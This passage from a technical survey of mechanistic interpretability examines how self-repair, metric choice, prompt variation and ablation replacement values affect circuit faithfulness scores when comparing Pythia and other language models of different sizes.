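Whether self-repair changes with model size is the subject of *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026). The study covers six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on IOI. The team looked for "retrieval heads", which often attend from the last word to the correct name or from the second "John" to the first. They ranked these heads by their direct contribution to the logit difference and replaced the outputs of the top ones with zeros. They then broke down the result as follows:

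H = D − R − B − N

- D, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the ablation removes.
- H, the harm, is how far the logit difference falls at the output.
- R is the release of copy suppression.
- B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs.
- N is the effect of the final normalisation.

The equation balances by construction, because N takes in whatever the other terms leave over.

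The ten highest-ranked heads contribute about 1.3 logits in one model and 3.7 in another, so ablating the same number of heads in every model would do unequal damage. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared the models at a deficit of 0.5 logits, estimated from the nearest ablations on either side. This deficit is between 10% and 13% of the normal logit difference in every model. In Pythia-410M, repair came to about 0.55 logits, so the damaged model favoured the right name slightly more than the intact one did. In Pythia-12B, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained unrepaired.

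A second experiment used new prompts and a deficit of about 0.8 logits. The last column is calculated, and a negative value means the repair exceeded the damage.

| Model | Deficit D | Release R | Other components B | Normalisation N | Harm H | H as a share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −8% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | −28% |
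| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 54% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 68% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 68% |

These results look more like a step than a gradual decline. The three smaller models repair all the damage, while the three larger ones repair less than half. The number of heads also jumps from 384 to 1,024 between 1.4B and 2.8B, so the step could depend on head count rather than parameter count. The unrepaired share still rises from 2.8B to 6.9B, where the number of heads stays the same. But that rise could come from differences between training runs, because there is only one trained model of each size and the study's error estimates cover only variation between prompts.

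The source of the repair changes too. Copy suppression provides most of it in Pythia-410M but almost none in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, where other heads provide nearly all of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot, favouring the right name too strongly in the middle layers, and that copy-suppression heads then correct this. These heads remove about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model, so the smaller model has more suppression to release. This explanation fits the two ends of the size range better than the middle. The overshoot also disappears when the team compares the right name with the average token instead of with "John".

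Tigges and colleagues reported that copy-suppression heads in Pythia raise the logit difference, which seems to contradict these results. But Gupta and colleagues took the two heads in each model whose weights best fit copy suppression, while Tigges and colleagues kept only heads whose ablation lowered the logit difference. Their rule excluded any head that lowers the logit difference, so both teams could be right about the heads they studied.

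### More heads, but a similar share

Gupta and colleagues identified the heads that respond to the damage by taking the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the positive response from the remaining attention heads, excluding the copy-suppression heads. The shares in this table are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Heads in total | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads | Responding heads | Share of all heads |
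|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 98 | 26% | 9 | 2.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 27 | 21% | 1 | 0.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 105 | 27% | 14 | 3.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 283 | 28% | 19 | 1.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 266 | 26% | 32 | 3.1% |
| Pythia-12B | 1,440 | 389 | 27% | 34 | 2.4% |

The 12B model has about four times as many retrieval heads and responding heads as the 410M model, but each kind makes up nearly the same share of all heads in both models. The 1B model, which has the fewest heads in total, also has the fewest of each kind. This suggests that the retrieval step spreads over more heads roughly in proportion to the number available. However, the cut-off for counting as a retrieval head is low, so many of the 389 retrieval heads may contribute very little.

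The responding heads still limit the harm to the answer in large models. When the team held the 34 heads in Pythia-12B at their normal outputs to stop them responding, the harm grew by about 0.30 logits. The net response of all the remaining heads, apart from the copy-suppression heads, was only 0.07. Other heads may have changed in the opposite direction and cancelled most of the benefit, but the team has not tested this. The two figures also measure different things, because blocking a head affects every later layer that reads from it.

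Different kinds of repair can also replace each other. In Pythia-1B, blocking the single responding head increased the harm by only 0.10 logits, although other components had been supplying 1.02 logits of repair. When the team also blocked the copy-suppression heads, the harm rose to 0.82, about the size of the whole deficit. The copy-suppression heads had apparently made up for the blocked backup.

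All of this evidence comes from one templated task and mostly from one model family, though Gupta and colleagues also tested Meta's OPT models. When they rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4-bit precision, the share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, and from 41% in OPT-125M to 98% in OPT-6.7B. When they removed a random half of the heads in the Pythia models, repair showed no steady trend with size, but that test also removes heads that might have done the repairing.

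### Effects on necessity and sufficiency scores

Suppose a researcher ablates heads that directly contribute 0.5 logits in both Pythia-410M and Pythia-12B. The logit difference rises by 0.05 in the small model and falls by 0.38 in the large one, so the heads seem important only in the large model, even though their direct contribution was the same in both. Scores from ablating one or a few components are therefore not comparable across sizes unless the researcher also reports how much direct contribution the ablation removed.

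Self-repair could also affect the measured size of circuits. If it hides more of the effect of patching an edge in small models than in large ones, ACDC with the same threshold will discard edges in a small model that it would keep in a large one. The large model's circuit will then look bigger even if the mechanism is the same.

Venkatesh had to ablate slightly more heads to destroy copying in Pythia-6.9B than in Pythia-1.4B. Weaker repair should make a behaviour easier to destroy, so if repair on copying is also weaker in the larger model, as it is on IOI, the increase is more likely to come from the mechanism spreading over more heads. The figures may then understate the spreading. But the increase is small, and no one seems to have measured repair on copying at both sizes.

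Sufficiency tests, by contrast, also ablate any backups outside the circuit, so those backups cannot take over. Leaving the backups out of the circuit barely lowers the score, as with the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues scored without them, because they contribute little while the main heads are working. A change in self-repair alone should therefore have little effect on the sufficiency of a circuit that contains all the main heads. Spreading the mechanism over more components does lower sufficiency when the circuit is limited to a fixed number of edges. For the same few heads, a larger model could score lower on sufficiency and higher on necessity, even if the algorithm is unchanged.

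Self-repair can still inflate a sufficiency score if the circuit includes backup heads but omits some of the main ones. The backups then take over inside the circuit, so it scores well even though the intact model makes little use of them.

### Finding hidden backups

A researcher who wants to count the backups at each model size first has to find them. Gong and colleagues show why the usual scores can fail with a model whose output is

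output = p + (1 − p) × b

Here p is 1 while the primary component is present and 0 after it is ablated, and b is the same for the backup. In the intact model, the output is 1 and stays at 1 when the backup is ablated. The gradient with respect to b is 1 − p, which is zero, so neither ablation nor the gradient can distinguish the backup from a component that does nothing. But once the primary component is gone, the output depends entirely on the backup.

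Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each candidate head both with and without the primary heads:

1. Ablate the candidate in the intact model and record how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the known primary heads.
3. Ablate the candidate as well and record the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

A high score means that the head became more important when the primary heads were gone, because the score subtracts the importance the head already had.

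The team tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary heads. Ablating them lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best score based on the intact model reached 67%, and EAP-IG reached 58%. When the team instead ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method ranked the same backups above other heads about 40% of the time, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

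Gong and colleagues also added the eight highest-scoring heads to a circuit that lacked backups. They compared how much ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference in the circuit and in the full model. The two drops differed by 0.47 without the added heads and by 0.24 with them, slightly better than the 0.30 for the circuit documented by Wang and colleagues. A simpler method that skips the subtraction narrowed the gap further, to 0.18. But its chosen heads were a worse match for the known backups in how ablating them changed the model's output, so a smaller gap does not prove that a method has found the right heads.

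In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, adding the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation to circuits for copying repeated text worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight. These models come from six families, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. The method is fast enough for a study that isolates size, since scoring every head in Llama-3.1 8B took about six minutes on one GPU. The researcher would still need to identify the primary heads separately in each model.

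### The number of valid explanations

In very small networks, researchers can list every possible circuit and count how many pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks with two hidden layers to compute logic gates. One network, with three neurons per hidden layer, computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in this network that gave the right answer on every test input. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as simpler logic gates, for more than 45,000 explanations in total.

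The team then increased the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five, and the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The median number of ways to match an algorithm's variables to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% rose from 8 to 3,700. The number of interpreted circuits grew more partly because a bigger circuit has many more possible interpretations. The counts are lower bounds, since the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

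These networks learned only one gate. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on more gates, the number of valid explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. A language model has far more components than these networks but also learns far more tasks, so the toy results do not show how the number of valid circuits changes between a small language model and a large one. They do show that more than one explanation can get a perfect score, and that there may be many more of these to find in a larger network.

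### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Circuits do not have to grow with the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss while everything else was mean-ablated. An edge in these circuits is a single nonzero weight, a much finer unit than a connection between two heads.

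The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a normal, dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. One circuit for closing strings needed only 12 nodes and 9 edges. Dense models may need larger circuits partly because of superposition, in which a network packs many concepts into the same neurons and spreads each concept over several of them. If so, circuit size depends on how the model stores concepts as well as on how many steps the task needs.

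Gao and colleagues also widened the sparse models while keeping the number of layers and nonzero weights fixed. The wider models had lower loss and smaller circuits. Each neuron had fewer connections, and the models had more neurons with which to represent concepts separately. Widening a dense model instead gives every neuron more connections.

In this comparison, circuit size fell as the sparse models grew, so the larger circuits found in bigger Pythia models may be partly due to how dense training arranges the weights. The result does not show that circuits shrink in dense models, which are the kind in wide use. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and the team found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

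## How the choice of metric can make a score fall

Most faithfulness scores are ratios, so a change in the denominator alone can change the score. Loss recovered, for example, divides by the difference between the baseline loss and the model's own loss, and that difference usually grows as models improve.

### The same gap with a different denominator

Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.5, which rises to 3.8 after scrubbing, and the baseline loss is 5.0. A larger model has a loss of 2.5 and the same baseline. This table shows two possible results of scrubbing the larger model.

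| Model | Model loss | Scrubbed loss | Gap | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 80% |
| Large, same gap | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 88% |
| Large, same percentage | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 80% |

In the second row, the score is eight points higher than the small model's even though scrubbing does the same damage. In the third row, the score is unchanged even though scrubbing does more damage. We therefore can't tell from the percentage alone whether the fit has changed.

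The baseline may also change with model size. *Causal scrubbing* takes its baseline from shuffled labels, and a more confident model has a higher loss when its predictions are scored against the wrong labels. If the larger model's baseline were 6.0, a gap of 0.3 would give a score of 91%.

The denominator can shrink with other baselines. In the induction experiments, the baseline was the loss when only the induction heads received a different text. A larger model might have other components that partly make up for those heads, so its baseline would be closer to its normal loss. If the baseline were 3.1, the same gap of 0.3 would give a score of 50%, which is 30 points below the small model's score.

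### Lost loss as lost training compute

The same gap in loss is more serious in a better model. Each further reduction in loss takes more training compute than the last, so a gap of 0.3 represents a larger share of the better model's compute.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the relationship between training compute and loss to judge how much of GPT-4's performance an autoencoder preserves. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from one layer of GPT-4, then replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. With zero ablation as the baseline, the reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss. But GPT-4's loss with the reconstruction was no better than that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The percentage was high because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's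 predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

The same conversion applies to the invented models above. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.1, the small model's scrubbed loss corresponds to 44% of its training compute. For the larger model, a gap of 0.3 corresponds to 32%, and a gap of 0.5 to 16%. By this measure, the larger model's explanation is worse in both cases, including the one where its percentage score is higher.

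This conversion requires a curve of loss against compute, which researchers can measure for ordinary text by training similar models with different amounts of compute. The method works less well for narrow tasks such as IOI, because a model may learn the task quite suddenly, and its loss on the task may then hardly change with further training.

Gao and colleagues also trained autoencoders on models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 features active at a time, the autoencoders for larger models needed more features in total to reach the same reconstruction error. This is evidence that a description of fixed size fits a larger model less well, although reconstruction error measures fit to activations, not behaviour.

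### Four measures of one circuit

The choice of metric can also determine whether a score rises or falls. Suppose two models choose only between "Mary" and "John", and each model's logits are the same on every prompt. The baseline for loss recovered is a coin flip, which has a loss of 0.69.

| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, full model | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Logit difference, circuit | 2.4 | 3.6 |
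| Share of logit difference kept | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the circuit | 100% | 100% |
| Loss recovered | 94% | 96% |
| KL divergence | 0.010 | 0.019 |

The share of the logit difference falls by 20 points because the full model's logit difference has doubled and the circuit's has grown by less. Accuracy is unchanged because the circuit still gives "Mary" the higher logit. Loss recovered rises slightly because the circuit now gives "Mary" a probability of 97% instead of 92%. The KL divergence nearly doubles because the full model now gives "Mary" 99.8%, and the circuit's distribution is further from the full model's than before. Something similar might partly explain why KL divergence rose in the larger Pythia models while accuracy on copying held steady.

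The measures also differ in other ways that affect comparisons between models.

| Measure | Can the circuit beat the full model? | Does it level off? | Does it count changes unrelated to the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Yes | No | No |
| Accuracy | Yes, if the model makes mistakes | Yes, once the right answer leads | Only if another token overtakes the right answer |
| Task loss | Yes, if the model has any loss | Yes, as the right answer nears certainty | Only if they alter the right answer's probability |
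| KL divergence | No, since zero is a perfect match | No | Yes |

Accuracy and task loss level off on tasks that are easy for a model, so they are poor at detecting damage on those tasks. More tasks are easy for larger models, so these measures may make their circuits look better than they are. KL divergence avoids this problem, but Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that it can become infinite in Pythia-160M because rounding in the software can give some tokens a probability of exactly zero.

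### Prompts on which the model has little preference

When a study averages the scores of individual prompts (a mean of ratios), a few prompts with denominators close to zero can dominate the average. Weak models probably have more of these prompts, so this method could lower small models' scores the most and make faithfulness seem to improve with size.

Wu and colleagues studied these extreme scores in GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so a poor score could not result from a circuit that suited other prompts better. Most circuits scored close to 1, but one differed from 1 by about 20. On that prompt, a circuit with 31 edges was off by 0.27, while some larger circuits were off by as much as 80.

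The worst scores were usually on prompts where the full model had little preference. The raw difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts than on others, so the extreme scores came from dividing by a small number. The team considers this variation largely benign.

However, their explanation implies that some of the shortfall is real. When the model's preference is stronger, the most important edges contribute much more, while minor edges contribute only slightly more. Minor edges therefore supply a larger share of the total on a prompt with a weak preference, so a circuit with a fixed number of edges misses a larger share. If the same holds between models, a model with weaker preferences could score lower with the same number of edges.

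Wu and colleagues recommend a ratio of means, which averages the circuit's and the model's behaviour over all prompts before dividing. This gives less weight to prompts with weak preferences and matches most searches, which also average over prompts when choosing edges. But opposite errors cancel. If a circuit keeps 150% of the behaviour on half the prompts and 50% on the other half, and the model's preference is equally strong on both, the ratio of means is 100%. Also reporting the average size of the raw error would reveal these errors.

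### Failures on single prompts

A circuit can also have a good average score even if it fails completely on a few prompts. To look for such failures, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the KL divergence between circuit and model on a million pairs of clean and counterfactual prompts for each of three tasks. It used the same kind of pairing as the original circuit studies. The circuits for IOI and greater-than are in GPT-2 small. The docstring circuit, which names the next argument in a Python function's documentation, is in a four-layer model without MLPs.

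| Circuit | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 1.65 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 3.29 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

The prompts on which the IOI circuit does worst look quite ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The full model correctly predicts "Stephen", but the circuit strongly favours "Jacob". The circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace, and the team suggests that components outside it may respond to romantic objects. They have not tested this explanation, and the prompts included only eight objects.

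A circuit can have a high KL divergence from the model and still give a correct answer. When any clean prompt could be paired with any counterfactual, the worst greater-than pair had a KL divergence of 5.31, but both the circuit and the model gave "95" as the most likely ending for a dispute that began in 1694. With the original pairing, one prompt had a KL divergence of 0.60, but the model's top answer was "30" and the circuit's was "21". Both answers were valid because the starting year was 1520. A worst-case comparison should therefore include the answers as well as the divergence.

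The worst result also depends on how many prompts the researcher tries. If large models are tested on fewer prompts to save compute, that alone will tend to make their worst results look better. Percentiles are safer but need enough data. The team calculates that 1,049 independent prompts are enough to use the sample's 99.5th percentile as an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. Using the sample's 99.95th percentile to bound the true 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000 prompts.

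### Statistical tests of a circuit

A score also needs a standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three strict tests and two more flexible ones:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
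- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that the researcher has added at random.
- **Sufficiency:** the circuit should be more faithful than most random circuits of a chosen size.
- **Partial necessity:** ablating the circuit should do more damage than ablating most random circuits.

The team applied these tests to six circuits. The two circuits in hand-programmed transformers passed all three strict tests. An induction circuit in a small model passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. The IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three. Removing about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, or about half from the greater-than circuit, hardly changed their faithfulness.

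These two circuits did much better on sufficiency. Both were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit of that size can still lack an edge that the task needs, so this standard is easier to meet than it sounds, but meeting it shows that the circuits are far from arbitrary.

The equivalence test avoids the denominator problem because it counts only how often the circuit does better or worse, not by how much. As a result, a circuit that is always slightly worse fails, while one that is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes.

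A circuit also passes the equivalence or independence test unless the data provide enough evidence against it. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass for lack of evidence. If a large model is tested on fewer prompts than a small one, its circuit is more likely to pass, so a comparison across sizes should use the same number of prompts.

### Variation between searches

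A difference between two models could also come from the researcher's choice of prompts or settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They repeated EAP-IG searches on IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement after changing the data in three ways. One was bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random from the original set and allows repeats.

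Circuit error in this table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Edge overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The spread is calculated from the published averages and is approximate.

| Change to the data | Mean circuit error | Standard deviation of error | Mean edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
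| Bootstrap resampling | 44% | 5 points | 56% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 30% | 3 points | 79% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 15% | 2 points | 80% |

Paraphrasing may look less harmful than it is, because the team did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. Agreement circuits had errors of at least 73% in the instruction-tuned Llama model, so leaving them out probably lowers the average error.

The bootstrap figures give a rough idea of how large a difference between two models must be to be statistically significant. If each model's circuit error has a standard deviation of about 5.4 points, the difference between two independent results has a standard deviation of about 7.7 points, so it would have to exceed about 15 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Variengien's causal scrubbing results for IOI imply a similar threshold of about 16 points between two such experiments. These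 thresholds are only illustrative, because they depend on the task, the model and the number of prompts.

Circuits were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small, which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that circuit discovery becomes harder in larger models. The difference could also come from architecture or training data, since the two models differ in both. They tentatively suggest requiring a mean edge overlap of at least 80% across 100 or more bootstrap samples before calling a circuit stable. This threshold applies to the edges of one circuit, so it can't be used to judge whether two models' faithfulness scores differ.

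Changing the search settings often changed a circuit's edges more than its error. The team tried seven combinations of settings on greater-than in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six gave an error of 19% or 20%, but one of those circuits had an overlap of only 9% with the team's reference circuit. The seventh, which used a different kind of mean ablation, had an error of 41%. On IOI, the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence of how stable a faithful circuit would be.

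A better search can reduce some of the variation. EAP-IG averages gradients with equal weight, whereas Wu, Tonin and Cevher weight each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step. They compared the two methods on samples of 1,000 prompts in four models, the largest of which was Pythia-2.8B. Their method's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but were not consistently more faithful.

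Variation between sentence templates is harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses very different circuits for different forms of the agreement task. In one test, they applied the circuit for one sentence to another sentence. The full model gave the right verb forms a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong ones, but the circuit from the other sentence gave the wrong forms a probability 0.22 higher than the right ones. A single circuit for the whole task can therefore score badly just because the prompts include many templates. Comparisons between models need the same mix of templates, preferably with a separate score for each template.

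### What to report

A comparison between model sizes should report the raw losses for the baseline, model and circuit, or the equivalent values for another measure, as well as the ratio, so that readers can see whether the gap has changed and recalculate the score with a different baseline. It should also report at least one measure of the whole output distribution, such as KL divergence, alongside the task measure. Finally, it should include a high percentile from the same number of prompts in each model and some of the prompts on which the circuit did worst.

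The difference between two models also needs an interval. One way to get it is to draw a bootstrap sample of prompts, repeat the search in both models, and compare the resulting circuits on a separate bootstrap sample of test prompts. After at least 100 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms an approximate interval. Using the same prompts for both models removes some of the variation that affects them equally. If the interval includes zero, the experiment has not established a change. The interval covers only variation between prompts, not between training runs.

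## How the replacement activations can make a score fall

The same circuit, tested on the same prompts with the same metric, can get different scores depending on which values replace the activations outside it. Each replacement can do damage beyond removing information. If this extra damage grows with model size, larger models will score lower even when their circuits are equally good.

### What the later layers receive

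Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of the prompts and 6 on the other half. The table shows the average squared error from each replacement in two cases. In the first, later layers read the number itself. In the second, they read only its distance from 5, which is always 1, so the component gives them no information about the prompt.

| Replacement | Value | Error in the number | Error in its distance from 5 |
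|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 26 | 16 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled | 4 or 6 | 2 | 0 |

Replacing the activation with zero does the most damage because it removes the typical value of 5 as well as the variation around it. The mean keeps the typical value, and it is the best constant if later layers respond linearly to the component. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice if the response is not linear. In the last column, the component carries no information, but mean ablation makes it look important because it substitutes 5, a value the component never outputs.

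A resampled value is always natural on its own. But if later layers use the number itself, resampling causes twice the average squared error of substituting the mean, because the new value varies as much as the old one. A resampled value can also contradict the activations around it. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads both signal that "John" has occurred before. If an experimenter overwrites only the induction heads, with activations from a sentence with three different names, later heads receive contradictory signals.

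Li and Janson argue that unnatural combinations are almost unavoidable. The neurons in a layer nearly determine one another's values, so changing any of them usually produces a combination that the model would never produce by itself. Many of these combinations are harmless because later layers respond to them as they would to normal ones.

### Deleted and inserted information

Li and Janson divide the damage from ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the effect of false information in the replacement activation, which can make the model respond as if to a different prompt or give it contradictory signals.

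Resampling a component can change a model's output much more than deleting the component's information would, as a variant of their example shows. A model chooses between two equally common answers, relies entirely on one component, and is 99% sure of its choice. If ablation only deleted the information, the model would give each answer 50%, and the KL divergence from its normal output would be 0.64. If the experimenter resamples the component instead, it carries the wrong answer half the time, and the average KL divergence is 2.25.

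If a model is 99.9% confident, deletion raises the loss by 0.69 and resampling raises it by 3.45. Larger models are often more confident, so resampling could raise their loss more even if the component carries the same information as in a smaller model.

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which overwrites a component with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over prompts x of KL( M(x) ‖ M(x, a) )

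M(x) is the full model's output distribution, and M(x, a) is its output with the component set to a. Gradient descent finds the best constant, a*, usually starting from the mean, while the model's weights stay fixed. In the example with 4 and 6, if later layers use the distance from 5, a* is either 4 or 6 and causes no error.

a* is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any of them. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average. Any extra damage from zeros, means or randomly resampled values must therefore come from spoofing.

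Li and Janson compared the replacements on IOI in GPT-2 small. The table gives the average KL divergence from the full model after ablating one head or MLP, and after ablating everything outside a circuit of 400 to 500 edges. They used a form of mask training to search for a separate circuit for each replacement. The matched counterfactual is the same sentence with three unrelated names.

| Replacement | One component | Circuit from the search | Random circuits |
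|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | – | – |
| Resampled from other IOI prompts | 0.0559 | 1.78 | 6.53 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.26 | 4.53 |
| Matched counterfactual | 0.0296 | 0.19 | 4.26 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.18 | 2.72 |

For the median component, optimal ablation does 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. Spoofing therefore accounts for most of the damage from the usual methods, at least for single components on this task. For circuits of 1,000 edges, Li and Janson report that optimal ablation gives a loss 32% lower than matched counterfactuals, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling.

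The choice of replacement also changes how a circuit compares with others. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size as the hand-built one has a loss 29% lower. Under the other replacements, the search found smaller circuits with losses 84% to 85% lower than the hand-built circuit's. Li and Janson take the smaller gap under optimal ablation as evidence for their method, since careful manual work probably found the important components. That reasoning is circular if the score is meant to check the manual work.

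Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal constants might also make a circuit look more faithful than it is, by activating pathways that the intact model does not use for the task. The random circuits are some evidence against this, because they stayed far from the full model even with the best constants that training found. However, this check used only 200 training steps instead of the usual 10,000, and covered only GPT-2 small.

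### Published circuits under other replacements

Wang and colleagues got a score of 87% for the IOI circuit by replacing the outputs of whole attention heads with mean values, except at the token positions where each head in the circuit is supposed to matter. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* changed these choices and got scores above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit.

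| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole components | Rises, to a median well over 100% at the specified positions |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Falls, though not significantly for edges |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Falls |
| Average over more prompts to compute the mean | Rises |
| Test only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than when it comes second |

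The median above 100% is awkward because an edge-level test at the specified positions matches the circuit's definition most closely. This test overwrites more of the model than the original test, yet the score rises, so the additional edges it overwrites must on balance have been lowering the logit difference.

The same study tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. The circuit named the right sport on 0% of prompts with resampled activations, and did far better with mean activations. The replacement prompt always concerned an athlete from a different sport, so resampling pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Replacing the whole model's activations with means instead gave about 33% accuracy, which is chance level. The researchers who found the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not every part it needs,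 so the 0% does not refute their claim. But a reader who compares it with the 87% for IOI in GPT-2 small could easily mistake it for a failure of circuits in larger models.

The right circuit is known for a transformer programmed by hand to report what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries information that the program uses only to find each character's position. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling from a prompt of the same length, which leaves the positions unchanged. Three automated searches that used resampling recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers also used resampling to define the correct circuit. On IOI, zero ablation similarly tests for the components that make the model predict a name at all, while replacing activations with their mean over similar sentences leaves many of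 those components intact.

### Whether the damage adds up with size

There is a simple argument that replacement damage should grow with the model. Suppose that an experimenter overwrites n components, and that each replacement shifts the logit difference by a random amount with standard deviation s. If the shifts are independent, they partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of

total error = s√n

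A model with 100 times as many components would then have 10 times the error. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-12B, the parameter count grows about 170-fold, but the number of heads and MLPs grows only about 27-fold, from 54 to 1,476, so the predicted error grows about fivefold.

Errors that are equally likely to go either way don't change the average logit difference, but they lower accuracy. If a circuit's logit difference averages 3.5 and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the circuit almost always favours the right name. With a standard deviation of 5.2, it favours the wrong name on a quarter of prompts while still averaging 3.5. The average falls only if the errors tend to lower the logit difference. Zero ablation, which Gupta and colleagues used in Pythia, could easily have this effect. A consistent shift also grows in proportion to n instead of √n.

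The argument assumes that s stays the same as models grow, but a larger model might divide a similar total among more components. If s shrinks as 1/√n, the total error does not grow.

It also assumes independence. If every pair of shifts has a correlation of ρ, the total error is

total error = s√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 components to 10,000 multiplies the error by about 96 instead of 10. But dependence can also reduce the error, because activations from one counterfactual prompt are consistent with one another. If the experimenter replaces every activation in the model with its value from a single prompt, the model processes that prompt without contradictions. Causal scrubbing loses some of this consistency because it draws more separate inputs as a hypothesis becomes more detailed.

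Normalisation limits the error but also shrinks the circuit's signal. If the errors double the length of the residual stream, normalisation halves both the error and the signal, so the error stays just as large relative to the signal and the average logit difference falls by half. Resampling may lengthen the stream less than this, because a resampled activation is usually about as long as the one it replaces. Self-repair could also offset some of the error.

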